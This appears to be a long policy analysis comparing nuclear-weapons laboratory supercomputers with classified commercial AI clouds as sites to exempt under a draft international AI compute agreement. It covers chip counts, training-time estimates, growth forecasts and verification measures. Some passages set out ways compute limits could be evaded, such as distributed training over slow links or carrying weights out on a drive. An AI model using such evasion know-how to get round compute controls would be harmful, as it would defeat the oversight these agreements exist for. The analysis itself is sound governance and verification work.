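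The appeals court in Washington sided instead with the Pentagon on 25 September, by two votes to one. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority thought the Pentagon's decision reasonable and accepted that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause operations to fail. Anthropic's lack of a kill switch does not fully resolve this concern, because a model can refuse a request as a result of its training even if the developer never touches it again. Despite evidence that Anthropic had no kill switch, Judge Gregory Katsas had stressed at the hearing in May that the model was "still unpredictable", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

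But the same worry applies to every frontier model, and OpenAI publicly promises to keep its safety controls running on the Pentagon's systems. The Pentagon would presumably answer that OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" and Anthropic didn't. If so, the decisive difference was the companies' terms and the department's trust in them, since OpenAI has at least as much technical ability to interfere.

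The Washington designation therefore stands for now. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

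The change on the networks was mostly complete before the appeals court ruled. Michael told reporters on 10 September that about 90% of the work had moved, that Maven had switched months earlier and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. The Pentagon had replaced its main classified model for most work in little more than six months. An exemption that listed approved models would have gone out of date in that time, but a list of data centres might not have needed changing.

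Michael's percentage may not cover everything. Breaking Defense noted in May that the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos model despite the ban. Mythos is strong at finding weaknesses in software, which would explain the NSA's interest. The reports do not establish where the NSA ran it, so it could have been in a commercial cloud or on the agency's own computers.

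### Where the two kinds of site merge

The break with Anthropic also affected the nuclear weapons complex. In early March 2026, NNSA told its teams to pause any NNSA-funded work that used Anthropic's models, and sent Anthropic stop-work orders. The weapons laboratories were evidently not relying on OpenAI alone, but the orders are not evidence that Claude ran on a classified laboratory machine.

On June 30, NNSA (2026) announced a cloud it had set up with Amazon for Secret/Restricted Data, meaning nuclear weapons information classified as Secret. It is the first cloud with "enterprise authorization" for such data. "Enterprise" presumably means that one approval covers the whole weapons complex, so a single site may have had a smaller cloud for Restricted Data before.

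The new cloud is meant to connect distant laboratories and factories, so that engineers who design a part and those who manufacture it can use the same tools and data. NNSA lists digital engineering, data analysis, and "advanced computing and simulation" among its uses, so its work overlaps with that of the laboratories' own machines. It will also host NNSA's first work for the Genesis Mission, a national programme to speed up science with AI. NNSA did not name any AI model in the announcement. Amazon could supply one through Bedrock, but nothing public confirms that it has.

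It is only partly clear who owns this cloud. Amazon's vice president for government work spoke of "our purpose-built government cloud infrastructure", which suggests that Amazon owns the servers and chips and NNSA rents them. The building could be one of Amazon's existing data centres for Secret work or a government site, since the Pentagon's rules, at least, allow commercial clouds on government premises. The network is probably part Amazon's and part NNSA's. Amazon would normally control the links between its own servers, but the links to the laboratories have to join NNSA's secure networks at some point, and NNSA has not published where.

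A computer that processes Restricted Data is therefore no longer necessarily government-owned. An exemption for "machines that process nuclear weapons data" would cover part of a commercial cloud, and Amazon could expand that part without NNSA buying a supercomputer.

A month later, on 30 July, CoreWeave and Leidos announced a joint classified AI cloud. CoreWeave rents AI chips to the largest AI developers, and Leidos is a government contractor with long experience of secret work. According to *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (Constantin, 2026), CoreWeave will put its AI platform inside Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIFs), the sealed, accredited rooms where agencies store and analyse intelligence. Leidos will handle accreditation, secure design, cyber operations and adapting the system to the agencies' missions. The intended customers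 are intelligence agencies and the War Department.

Constantin argues that CoreWeave's obstacle is clearance rather than chips. If that is right, partnerships like this could open classified work to companies that have plenty of AI hardware but have never built a Secret or Top Secret region. A list of the four established operators would then leave out some of the places where classified AI runs.

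This division of labour leaves open who owns the chips and the building. CoreWeave's business is renting out chips, so it may well own the ones in the SCIFs, but it could also install its software on chips that an agency has bought. Contractors and government agencies both have SCIFs, so the building might belong to Leidos, another company or the customer. The network inside would run CoreWeave's platform under Leidos's security arrangements, and any connection to an agency's classified network would need that agency's approval. If the government owned the room and the chips, and CoreWeave supplied only software and staff, the site would closely resemble a weapons laboratory's contractor-run supercomputer.

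## How much computing power does each have, and which is likelier to grow?

El Capitan has about as much AI computing power as 44,000 H100 chips, and Venado about as much as 2,600. Nobody has published a figure for the classified clouds, but they look more likely to grow than the supercomputers. Amazon plans to add nearly 1.3 gigawatts of capacity for government customers, roughly 40 times what El Capitan draws. If a little over 5% of that capacity went to Secret and Top Secret regions, it would add as much AI computing power as El Capitan has.

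### Counting the chips

To convert a machine to H100-equivalents, multiply the number of chips by the speed of one chip on 16-bit numbers, then divide by the H100's 990 trillion operations per second. This is easy for Venado, because the graphics processor in each Grace Hopper superchip is about as fast as an H100. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI hardware, lists a German public supercomputer with 23,536 of these superchips as about 24,000 H100-equivalents. So one superchip counts as one H100:

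Venado: 2,560 × 1 ≈ 2,600 H100-equivalents

Published chip counts for El Capitan differ. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Reference Systems* gives 44,544. Lockwood, in *El Capitan*, a page on a supercomputing specialist's own website, gives 45,056 for a benchmark run in November 2025. A table in which Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory compares its machines gives 46,080. A cabinet holds 512 chips, and these totals come to exactly 87, 88 and 90 cabinets, so the sources probably just include different cabinets. Lockwood thinks the 88th was the original test system. AMD rates the chip at 980.6 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so the lowest count gives

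El Capitan: 44,544 × 980.6 / 990 ≈ 44,100 H100-equivalents

and the highest gives about 45,600, a difference of 3%.

The discrepancy in the speed of the chips is larger. The laboratory's table gives El Capitan a 16-bit peak of 18,248 quadrillion operations per second, which is 396 trillion per chip, or 40% of AMD's figure. On that basis El Capitan would have about 18,400 H100-equivalents. Livermore does not explain the difference. Its total for high-precision arithmetic is close to what the chips' vector units can do, but about half what their matrix units can do. The 16-bit total may also leave out some of the matrix hardware, which AI training mainly relies on.

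AMD's number is better here because the H100's 990 trillion operations per second is also a manufacturer's theoretical peak. But a government that wanted its machine to look small could cite a lower figure from its own laboratory's website, so an agreement that counted H100-equivalents would need to specify a speed for each type of chip.

The laboratories also have smaller machines with the same AMD chips. By the same conversion, Tuolumne has about 4,600 H100-equivalents, El Dorado at Sandia about 1,500 and rzAdams at Livermore about 500. With Venado and El Capitan, the total is roughly 53,000, though some of that capacity, including Tuolumne, is for unclassified work. Even rzAdams, the smallest, which fills a single cabinet, has more than 30 times the draft agreement's threshold of 16.

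### How long a training run would take

No training run reaches a chip's theoretical peak, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. A common assumption for large runs is that they achieve 40% of the peak, which is called 40% utilisation. The time for a run is then

time = operations / (H100-equivalents × 990 trillion × 0.4)

For 10²⁴ operations, the most that the draft agreement would allow anyone, this gives

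Venado: 10²⁴ / (2,560 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4) ≈ 986,000 seconds, or about 11 days

El Capitan: 10²⁴ / (44,100 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4) ≈ 57,000 seconds, or about 16 hours

Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic at half speed, which would cut both times by a factor of 2.5, to about four and a half days for Venado and six and a half hours for El Capitan.

These figures assume that the laboratory gives the whole machine to one job, which would be unusual for a weapons-simulation computer. But even a tenth of El Capitan could reach 10²⁴ operations in a week. The laboratories are more likely to fine-tune an existing model on their own data than to train one from scratch. The draft's limit for fine-tuning is 10²³ operations, which Venado could reach in a little over a day.

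The largest training run that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4, used approximately 5 × 10²⁶ operations, or 500 times the draft's limit. Venado would need almost 16 years for a run of that size. El Capitan would need about 11 months if its managers stopped all weapons simulation throughout, and even that is probably too slow to be worthwhile. Epoch AI estimates that runs should last no more than about nine months, because a competitor who started later with better chips, better methods and more money would overtake a longer one. In nine months, El Capitan could complete about four fifths of the computation used to train Grok 4.

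Grok 4 came out in July 2025, so it is a dated comparison. The computing power used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold each year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, and companies rarely publish how much their newest models required. A training run five times as large as Grok 4's would occupy El Capitan for four and a half years.

The weapons laboratories therefore can't realistically train a frontier model on these machines, but they could easily exceed the limits in the draft. An exempt El Capitan would hardly matter if everyone else were still free to build the largest models they could, but if everyone else had stopped at 10²⁴ operations, it could train a model beyond that limit every day.

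Running a finished model takes far less hardware than training one. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills 2 terabytes. Each of El Capitan's nodes has 512 gibibytes of memory, so four nodes could just hold the model, and eight could hold it with plenty of room left for users' questions. El Capitan has more than 11,000 nodes, enough for about 1,400 copies at eight nodes each. If most of the danger comes from using powerful models in large numbers, rather than from training them, El Capitan is a bigger concern than it appears from its training times.

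### How fast the frontier left El Capitan behind

When Livermore accepted El Capitan in October 2024, the largest AI data centre in the world was xAI's Colossus 1, with about 100,000 H100-equivalents. El Capitan had 44% as much computing power. Epoch AI finds that the largest site's computing power has since doubled every seven months. It projected that xAI's Colossus 2 would reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* still described Colossus 2 as the largest that November. On those figures, El Capitan's computing power fell from 44% to 4% of the largest site's in two years.

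Alibaba's data centre at Zhangbei had about 130,000 H100-equivalents in January 2026, so El Capitan had a third as much computing power as a major Chinese site. Chinese negotiators would probably care more about that ratio than about how El Capitan compares with Colossus 2.

### Amazon's plan

Amazon announced on 24 November 2025 that it would spend up to $50 billion to add nearly 1.3 gigawatts of computing capacity for government customers, using both its own Trainium chips and Nvidia's. Amazon says it already serves more than 11,000 government agencies.

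Amazon's planned addition of 1,300 megawatts is about 43 times the 30 megawatts that El Capitan drew while running a benchmark, according to Lockwood. Livermore's own table gives El Capitan a peak of 36 megawatts, which would make Amazon's plan about 36 times larger. The second comparison may be fairer, because Amazon's figure is presumably a maximum as well. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) compares the power use of a 300-megawatt site to that of 250,000 households. At that rate, El Capitan's 30 megawatts would supply 25,000 households, and Amazon's addition would supply about a million.

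Power is a poor measure of computing, however. A better guide is a site that Amazon has already built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana. Epoch AI estimates that it has about 700,000 H100-equivalents, 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity and $35 billion in capital costs. Applying the same ratio to the government plan gives

1.3 × 700,000 / 1.1 ≈ 830,000 H100-equivalents

This is about 19 times El Capitan's computing capacity. The gap is narrower than the difference in electrical power suggests, because El Capitan has more than twice as much 16-bit computing per megawatt as New Carlisle. This is probably partly because New Carlisle's power figure includes cooling and everything else on the site. But Amazon will presumably use newer, more efficient chips for much of the government capacity, which would push the total above 830,000.

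The price suggests that Amazon is probably planning to fill most of the space with AI chips. At New Carlisle's cost per gigawatt, 1.3 gigawatts would cost about $41 billion, not far below Amazon's ceiling of $50 billion. Ordinary servers would cost much less.

Amazon will spread the new capacity across its Top Secret regions, its Secret regions and GovCloud, which is for unclassified government work. It has not published how much each will get, and most of it could go to GovCloud. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle also have not published how many AI chips are in their existing classified regions. Those regions might already have more computing power than El Capitan, or they might have a few thousand chips.

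Amazon's plan is so large that its classified capacity would exceed El Capitan's even if most of the plan were unclassified. El Capitan's 44,100 H100-equivalents are 5.3% of the 830,000 Amazon plans, so if a tenth of Amazon's capacity were classified, it would equal nearly two El Capitans.

| Computing | H100-equivalents | Time for 10²⁴ operations | Time for 5 × 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
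| Venado | 2,600 | 11 days | 16 years |
| El Capitan | 44,100 | 16 hours | 11 months |
| A tenth of Amazon's plan | 83,000 | 8 hours | 6 months |
| All of Amazon's plan | 830,000 | 51 minutes | 18 days |

The two Amazon rows are hypothetical and assume that all the chips work together on one run. In practice, Amazon would split the chips between distant regions and networks of different classification, and customers would be using most of them for other things.

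It isn't clear how much Amazon has built. The company said construction would begin in 2026 but did not disclose the details, according to Bisnow, a property news outlet. By early December 2026 Amazon did not appear to have announced a start. Work may have begun quietly, since a company has good reasons not to advertise the site of a Top Secret data centre, or it may be late.

### What the laboratories have planned

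The weapons laboratories are also adding computing power. Their next large machines are Mission and Vision at Los Alamos, which the Department of Energy first announced in October 2025 (Bennet 2026, *NNSA, HPE, NVIDIA to Build 2 Supercomputers at Los Alamos National Laboratory*). HPE will build both around Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest platform. NNSA expects full deployment in 2027 and 2028 and says the platform will support AI agents as well as simulation.

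NNSA has not published either machine's chip count, power or cost, so outsiders cannot yet convert them to H100-equivalents. They may be much more powerful than Venado. At least one is presumably for unclassified work, because the loss of Venado to open science was a big reason for the new machines.

The laboratories are at a disadvantage because they will wait two to three years between the announcement of a machine and its full use. The largest AI data centre in the world had 370,000 H100-equivalents in October 2025. Epoch AI expects the largest by January 2028 to be Meta's Hyperion, with 3.7 million. The computing power of the largest data centre is therefore likely to grow about tenfold while Los Alamos waits for its machines.

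Keeping up would be very expensive for the laboratories. When El Capitan was new, it had 44% of the computing power of the largest site at the time. To have the same share in January 2028, a machine would need about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, or as much computing power as 37 El Capitans. At El Capitan's price of $600 million each, those would cost $22 billion, and they would draw 1.1 gigawatts. Newer chips would reduce both figures, but probably not by enough to fit the budget for a laboratory supercomputer.

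The strongest political support for more laboratory computing comes from the Genesis Mission, which President Trump created by executive order on the same day Amazon announced its plan. At the mission's first summit, in July 2026, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, announced more than $5 billion in federal commitments (Burt 2026, *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*). The Department of Energy named the first 278 projects. One of the programme's official challenges is to speed up the design of weapons systems.

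The $5 billion covers a wide range of science, from chronic disease to the power grid, and no public breakdown gives the share for classified supercomputers at the weapons laboratories. Even if NNSA could spend all of it on computers, it would have a tenth of Amazon's ceiling.

Some of the programme's computing will come from companies. Microsoft is contributing $60 million, including $40 million in credits for researchers to use its cloud over three years. Burt fairly calls this "a mere drop in the bucket", but free credits are a cheap way to get researchers used to renting. NNSA's first Genesis work will also run on its new Amazon cloud for Restricted Data. So political support for AI at the laboratories does not necessarily lead to more government-owned machines.

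NNSA itself raised the same possibility a week after the executive order, when it asked outsiders for ideas on "Transformational AI Capabilities for National Security". ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA requests info on AI capabilities in national security* (2025) lists topics including classified environments for developing and deploying AI, preparing training data, and partnership models. NNSA asked cloud providers, AI developers and others to reply by 23 January 2026.

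This request for information is good evidence that NNSA wants to develop AI on classified networks and not only use finished models there, although such a request does not commit an agency to buy anything. It also suggests that NNSA was open to a company providing the computers. NNSA announced the Amazon cloud five months after the deadline. Nothing public links the two, but the timing suggests they may be connected.

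### Why companies can grow faster

The long-term trend favours companies. Pilz and colleagues assembled data on 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025. Industry's share of their total computing power rose from 40% to 80%, while the public sector's fell below 20%. The leading industry systems grew 2.7-fold each year and the leading public ones 1.9-fold. At those rates, industry systems grow about 20-fold in three years and public ones about 7-fold. Epoch AI finds a similar gap in total installed capacity, which grew 2.7-fold a year in the private sector and 1.8-fold in the public sector.

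Pilz and colleagues think their data cover only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, because many owners publish little. Their public-sector category includes universities and foreign governments as well as the American weapons laboratories. Classified cloud regions would be among the systems least likely to appear in the dataset, which was built from company announcements and public rankings.

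Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. All except Meta run classified clouds for the United States. These four already have the chips, engineers and suppliers that a large classified cloud region needs, although they can't simply connect an existing commercial data centre to a secret network.

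The commercial cloud companies have far more money to spend on computing than the weapons laboratories do. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic, which rents much of its capacity from such companies, spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. That would buy an El Capitan every five or six days. In an August 2026 newsletter listed on its *AI data centers*, Epoch AI also judged that a lack of financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier computing. A weapons laboratory, by contrast, has to wait for Congress to fund its next machine.

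How the two kinds of owner add chips may be just as important. Between June 2025 and March 2026, Amazon's New Carlisle site grew from 300,000 H100-equivalents to 690,000. El Capitan's benchmark runs in November 2024 and November 2025 differed by one cabinet of 512 chips. A laboratory buys a supercomputer as a single system, tests it as a whole and keeps it for years, and its scientists tune their programs for that hardware. A cloud company can add a hall of new chips next to the old ones and offer customers both.

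Pilz and colleagues found that the computing power of the leading systems grew about 1.6-fold each year from having more chips and another 1.6-fold from having better ones. El Capitan's chip dates from December 2023, and the laboratory will get little benefit from either trend until it replaces the machine.

Procurement is also quicker for a cloud customer. An agency that needs more computing power can rent it under an existing contract if the cloud region has spare chips. It does not have to design a machine, choose a manufacturer or find a building with enough power. The work still needs security approval, but much of that approval is reusable.

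Classified cloud regions would not grow without demand from agencies. The evidence for that demand is indirect, mainly the Pentagon's eight agreements of May 2026 and the rapid take-up of GenAI.mil, its unclassified AI service. If staff want the same tools for secret work, they will need chips available all day to run AI models. A cloud region suits that use better than a supercomputer, which runs jobs from a queue.

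AI agents could make demand grow faster than the number of users, because one person can run many agents at once. According to Epoch AI, capacity for running agents in the wider industry grew 4.6-fold in a year, while total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Classified use may lag because each new model has to go through security testing before agencies can use it, but there is no obvious reason to expect it to fall.

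### Why the clouds might not grow

A dispute between the government and its suppliers could slow the growth of classified commercial clouds. Officials who dealt with the Anthropic dispute may prefer computers that no company can withdraw. But the Pentagon replaced Anthropic's models and stayed on the commercial cloud, and NNSA made its own agreement with Amazon for Restricted Data a few months later. A similar dispute with a cloud operator would be more serious, because the operator owns the chips and often the building.

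Deseret News (2025) noted that Amazon's plan could also leave the government more reliant on one company, whose cloud had failed badly not long before. The obvious remedy is to divide the work among several clouds, as the Pentagon already does by buying from four companies. That would slow Amazon's growth, but not necessarily the growth of classified clouds overall.

Cost is a stronger objection. Commercial customers can't use spare chips in a region dedicated to Secret work, so if agencies rent less than expected, those chips sit idle while AI developers elsewhere are short of them. Amazon said it would spend "up to" $50 billion, and it has not published any commitment by agencies to rent a minimum amount. If demand is weak, Amazon could build less or put most of the chips in GovCloud, where more customers can use them.

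Owning a machine can also be cheaper for an agency with steady work. El Capitan cost about $13,600 per H100-equivalent. New Carlisle cost about $50,000, but that includes the land, buildings and power equipment for a new site, and a laboratory often has some of these already. The comparison is too rough to prove that owning is cheaper, but renting has no clear advantage for customers such as the weapons laboratories, which keep their computers busy day and night.

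Electricity supply could limit growth at both kinds of site. Pilz and colleagues expect it to be the main constraint on the growth of AI supercomputers. Amazon needs more than a gigawatt, so a shortage of grid connections could delay its plan by years. A laboratory could more easily find another 30 megawatts, so the laboratories might grow faster in percentage terms for a while. But Amazon also has an advantage in finding power, because it can spread the new capacity over several sites.

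The government may also want its own machines. It is buying Mission and Vision, and the Pentagon's security rules already allow clouds that the government owns and contractors operate. An intelligence agency could buy tens of thousands of chips and hire a company to run them. That would increase classified AI computing, but little of it would be commercially owned.

This last possibility seems the most important, because the other objections are mainly reasons for delay or for changing suppliers. Overall, though, the case for growth is stronger for the clouds. By the end of 2028, classified commercial regions will probably have more AI computing power than the weapons laboratories' classified machines, and they may already have more. The laboratories will probably grow in a few large steps, which they will announce in advance. The clouds can grow continuously and without any announcement,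 so it would be harder to set a cap on their exempt capacity.

### What would change the forecast

The most useful evidence would be how Amazon splits the planned capacity between classified and unclassified use. If less than 5% were for Secret and Top Secret regions, the plan would add less classified computing power than one El Capitan, and its size would give the forecast much less support. The forecast would also be weaker if there were still no sign of construction by the end of 2027, because Amazon would then be unlikely to have much of the new capacity running in 2028.

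The chip count of the laboratories' Mission and Vision systems should show whether NNSA has decided to build on the scale of AI companies. A total of 50,000 or 100,000 H100-equivalents would be a normal step up from El Capitan, but several hundred thousand would mean that it had decided to do so. A budget request for several billion dollars' worth of AI hardware would be an earlier sign, since NNSA needs the funding before it can buy the machines.

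Which of the two grows faster could depend as much on the terms of new contracts as on their size. If intelligence agencies began to buy the chips themselves and pay companies such as CoreWeave only to run them, classified AI would keep growing, but the government would own a growing share of it. If NNSA instead moved both its weapons simulations and its AI work to Amazon's cloud, the laboratories might not need a successor to El Capitan.

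## Which is easier to fence off?

A weapons laboratory's supercomputer is easier to fence off from commercial AI than a classified cloud region. It is a single named machine in a guarded hall, which the laboratory buys once and rarely changes. A cloud region is also cut off from the internet, but its operator can fill it with the same chips, software and spare parts as its commercial data centres, and can enlarge it one rack at a time. The laboratories' weakness is that the chips they use to run AI also simulate nuclear weapons.

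A useful fence has to stop companies from moving ordinary training runs inside to escape the limits, and stop anyone from bringing out a model that the limits would have forbidden. That takes boundaries around the building, the network, the stock of chips and the model weights. A gap in one can make the others useless. For example, locking the building and air-gapping the network achieves little if an engineer can walk out with the weights on a drive.

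### The building

El Capitan's AI chips fill about 90 cabinets at a publicly known address. An agreement could exempt only the hall that houses them, rather than all of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Exempting the whole laboratory would also exempt its unclassified machines with the same AMD chips and every computer it installed later.

A cloud region is a group of data centres, so its fence would have several parts. The Pentagon requires companies to use dedicated infrastructure for Secret work, which gives negotiators a starting point for drawing the boundary. But the Pentagon authorises a service rather than a building, so an exemption tied to the authorisation might grow whenever the service did. The exemption would therefore have to list buildings, or halls within them.

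Constantin reports that the classified cloud CoreWeave and Leidos are planning will run inside secure intelligence facilities. Agencies and contractors have many of these, so this cloud could be even harder to fence off. Under the draft agreement, parties may not spread AI chips over so many locations that nobody can monitor them all, and the agreement's technical body could order them to consolidate the chips. A few racks in each of a hundred secure rooms would probably break that rule, even if every room were well guarded.

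### The network

Both kinds of site are air-gapped, so a company can't simply connect exempt chips to its commercial ones over the internet. But people elsewhere still need access to the machines. Staff at Livermore and Sandia use Venado from their own laboratories, and military users reach the cloud regions over the Pentagon's secret networks. If those links are fast enough, several sites could train a model together. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each might jointly carry out a large training run.

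They also work out how a deliberately slow link could prevent this. Their example is Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta with 405 billion weights, running on groups of 128 H100s. In training, each group has to exchange a full set of corrections to the weights every 6.2 seconds, which takes about 131 gigabytes per second in each direction. A group that only answers questions needs about 85 kilobytes per second, because it sends and receives only text. The training traffic is about 1.5 million times as large, and even if better methods reduced it ten-thousandfold, to 13.1 megabytes per second, it would still be about 150 times the traffic for answering questions.

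Scher and Thiergart propose these limits for links between groups of chips inside a data centre. For a link that leaves a whole exempt site, the margin is much smaller. El Capitan has the capacity of about 345 such groups, so answering questions at full load could take

345 × 85 kilobytes per second ≈ 29 megabytes per second

But two sites training together with the improved methods might need only about 13 megabytes per second between them, since each site could act as one very large group. A cap of 29 megabytes per second would block ordinary distributed training, but perhaps not the best methods a determined government could develop. Negotiators could probably set the cap lower, because text compresses well and users rarely keep every chip busy.

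A slow link would be a bigger problem for cloud regions than for the laboratories. Cloud customers bring large datasets, and a company with two regions at the same classification level presumably copies data between them so that one can take over if the other fails. The laboratories must also move large simulation files, but only between a few known places.

Limiting a site's network link does not stop someone from carrying data in or out on a drive. A company could bring code and training data into a classified region, do the whole training run there and carry the weights out. An air gap does not guarantee complete separation either, since Finley (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, reported that an AI model had found weaknesses in highly secure government systems during a test.

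### The stock of chips

The laboratories have their clearest advantage at the chip boundary. El Capitan's hardware differed by only one cabinet between benchmark runs a year apart. Adding another 10,000 chips to the hall would require power, cooling and a purchase order, none of which would be routine for a finished machine.

All of that is routine in a cloud region. The Pentagon expects a classified service to be a close copy of the commercial one, so a rack in a Secret hall may be identical to one in an ordinary data centre, and the same suppliers deliver both. Chips also fail, so in a large region someone would nearly always have an innocent reason to carry replacements in and broken parts out.

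The draft agreement has rules that would help protect the boundary around an exempt site. A party has to give 14 days' notice before it transfers any AI chips, and the technical body has to approve the move. Broken chips count as working until officials certify their destruction, and nobody may salvage or resell the parts without permission. But these rules help only if the exemption leaves them in force, and an agency that wants secrecy might well ask to be excused from them.

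Without notice of transfers, the other parties would have to rely on the register of chips that each party updates every 90 days. Amazon's New Carlisle site added about 390,000 H100-equivalents in nine months, or about 130,000 every 90 days. A classified region that grew as fast could add the equivalent of three El Capitans between updates, though none is known to have grown nearly that fast.

The laboratories have a different problem with chips. The same nodes run both AI work and weapons simulations, so there are no separate AI chips to fence off. Even if NNSA needed just a tenth of the machine for AI, an exemption would have to cover all 44,100 H100-equivalents, unless the laboratory permanently set aside particular nodes and gave up some of the flexibility that makes a shared machine worthwhile.

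### Two rules against shared sites

Verification proposals include two rules about what should be near AI chips. One, in the draft agreement, is that parties would aim to avoid housing AI chips in the same declared facility as unrelated computers. Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent the 1991 START I treaty, which kept intercontinental missiles away from space-launch sites to make monitoring easier. Scher and Thiergart give two practical reasons for the separation. If a data centre does only AI work, its total electricity use is a clue to what the chips are doing, and other work that uses a lot of power would obscure that clue. Separate buildings would also make it possible to enforce the agreement against the AI chips without disrupting everything else.

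Venado clearly breaks this rule, since more than a quarter of its superchips have only conventional processors. El Capitan might comply with the wording, because each of its main chips contains a graphics processor and counts as AI hardware. But a rule about hardware can't separate AI from weapons physics when the same chips do both, so El Capitan's simulations would confuse the electricity readings just as much as a separate computer would. The same problem arises on Venado, where staff were using the computer to study the ageing of plutonium, according to Defense Daily's *Los Alamos Launches OpenAI Models on Venado Supercomputer*.

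The existing cloud regions probably break it too. The oldest opened years before the current demand for AI chips, and agencies use these regions for storage, databases and ordinary software. But a cloud company could comply as it expands by putting new AI chips in separate buildings. Scher and Thiergart rate the separation as highly feasible within one to two years. That seems realistic for a new cloud hall, but not for a supercomputer built to do both jobs.

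It is debatable how much this should count against the laboratories. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their rule is "not strictly necessary" and may not be desirable, because AI chips are often kept beside other computers and moving them could be more trouble than monitoring a mixed site.

The other rule is a bigger problem for the laboratories. Scher and Thiergart advise against placing AI data centres on sensitive military sites, because inspectors who come to count chips might also learn about other work there, and because the chips become harder to track. Los Alamos and Livermore design nuclear warheads, which makes them about as sensitive as a site can be. NNSA is unlikely to move El Capitan elsewhere so that Chinese inspectors can visit it.

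Cloud regions are easier to fence off if they stand on the company's own land, because inspectors could reach them without walking through a weapons laboratory. But the Pentagon also allows commercial clouds on military premises, and those would present the same difficulty as the laboratories. A private site removes the risk that an inspector sees a warhead component on the way in, but the computers hold secrets wherever they are, so an inspection could still expose a customer's data.

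### Who holds the weights

The weights are the hardest thing to fence off, because they are easy to copy and copying leaves the original in place. At Los Alamos, the government has its own copy of o3 on its own machine. OpenAI could end the licence, but there is no public evidence that it could switch the model off. Laboratory staff could technically copy the weights to El Capitan or train them further, whether or not the licence allows it.

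Cloud customers usually have no copy of the weights, which stay with whoever operates the service. OpenAI says it could terminate its contract with the Pentagon if the department broke the terms. It is less clear whether OpenAI could then remove its weights from an air-gapped region without the government's cooperation. Anthropic had no technical control over Claude Gov after delivering it. A developer can therefore have almost as little control over a model in a cloud as OpenAI has over o3 on Venado, so negotiators would need to know what the contract says as well as the type of site.

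The two arrangements guard against different kinds of cheating. When a copy of the model runs on a government machine, the company has little opportunity to use the exempt chips for its own products, but the government can do what it likes with the model. When a company serves the model, agency staff can't easily take it, but the company has access to both the secret and commercial versions, and a financial reason to use one to improve the other.

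Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping weights inside the data centre that trained them, or a few others. Monitors would then know everywhere a model could run. The idea comes too late for models like o3 and ChatGPT, which their developers trained commercially before taking copies into classified networks. It could still apply to versions trained inside those networks. Scher and Thiergart think the necessary security would take one to five years, and it would have to stop the host country's own staff from removing the weights, which is much harder than keeping out thieves.

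Another option is to encrypt a model so that only particular chips can decrypt it, which could stop a stolen copy from running elsewhere. This would be weak protection against the host, however, because the government and its contractors have physical access to all the chips and might be able to extract their secret keys.

American secrecy law already restricts some of what can leave an exempt site. Presumably nobody could lawfully sell a model that a laboratory had fine-tuned on Restricted Data. But secrecy law doesn't enforce limits on computing. If a company trained an enormous model on public text inside an exempt site, the weights would contain nothing secret, and security officers would have little reason to keep them there. An agreement would need its own ban on taking such a model out. The danger is greater in the commercial clouds, where the operator may have enough chips for the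 training run and customers for the model.

### Retraining, updates and what comes back

Further training is technically easiest at a laboratory that already has the weights, though the licence may forbid it. There is more evidence about the Pentagon's plans, but it is disputed. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a contract document under which OpenAI was to deliver "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models". The document defines these as national security models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the Pentagon say this was a draft and that OpenAI rejected the wording about refusals. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation. The agreement OpenAI signed on 27 February for classified networks has the same heading about refinement,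 but the Pentagon blacked out all the text beneath it.

For a fence, the word "refinement" matters more than the argument over refusals. Refinement probably includes some further training, and it matters where OpenAI does it. If OpenAI does the training in the classified region, the region is a training site as well as a place to run finished models. If it uses its ordinary data centres, as Anthropic presumably used its own to train Claude Gov, the computing for a military model takes place outside the fence. Ordinary limits would then apply, which is good for the agreement, but the Pentagon might ask to exempt part of a commercial data centre as well.

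Updates are a second reason for things to cross the boundary. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters in September that relying on a single model had been a mistake. Vincent reports that he wanted several because the leading company changes "every month". With several suppliers releasing new versions, someone would constantly be carrying weights into the classified clouds. The laboratories could choose to do the same, but the only publicly described delivery to them is that of o3.

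A strict agreement would itself reduce this traffic, because there would be few better models to deliver if the parties had stopped large training runs. If an exempt site kept receiving better models, that would be a sign that someone was still training.

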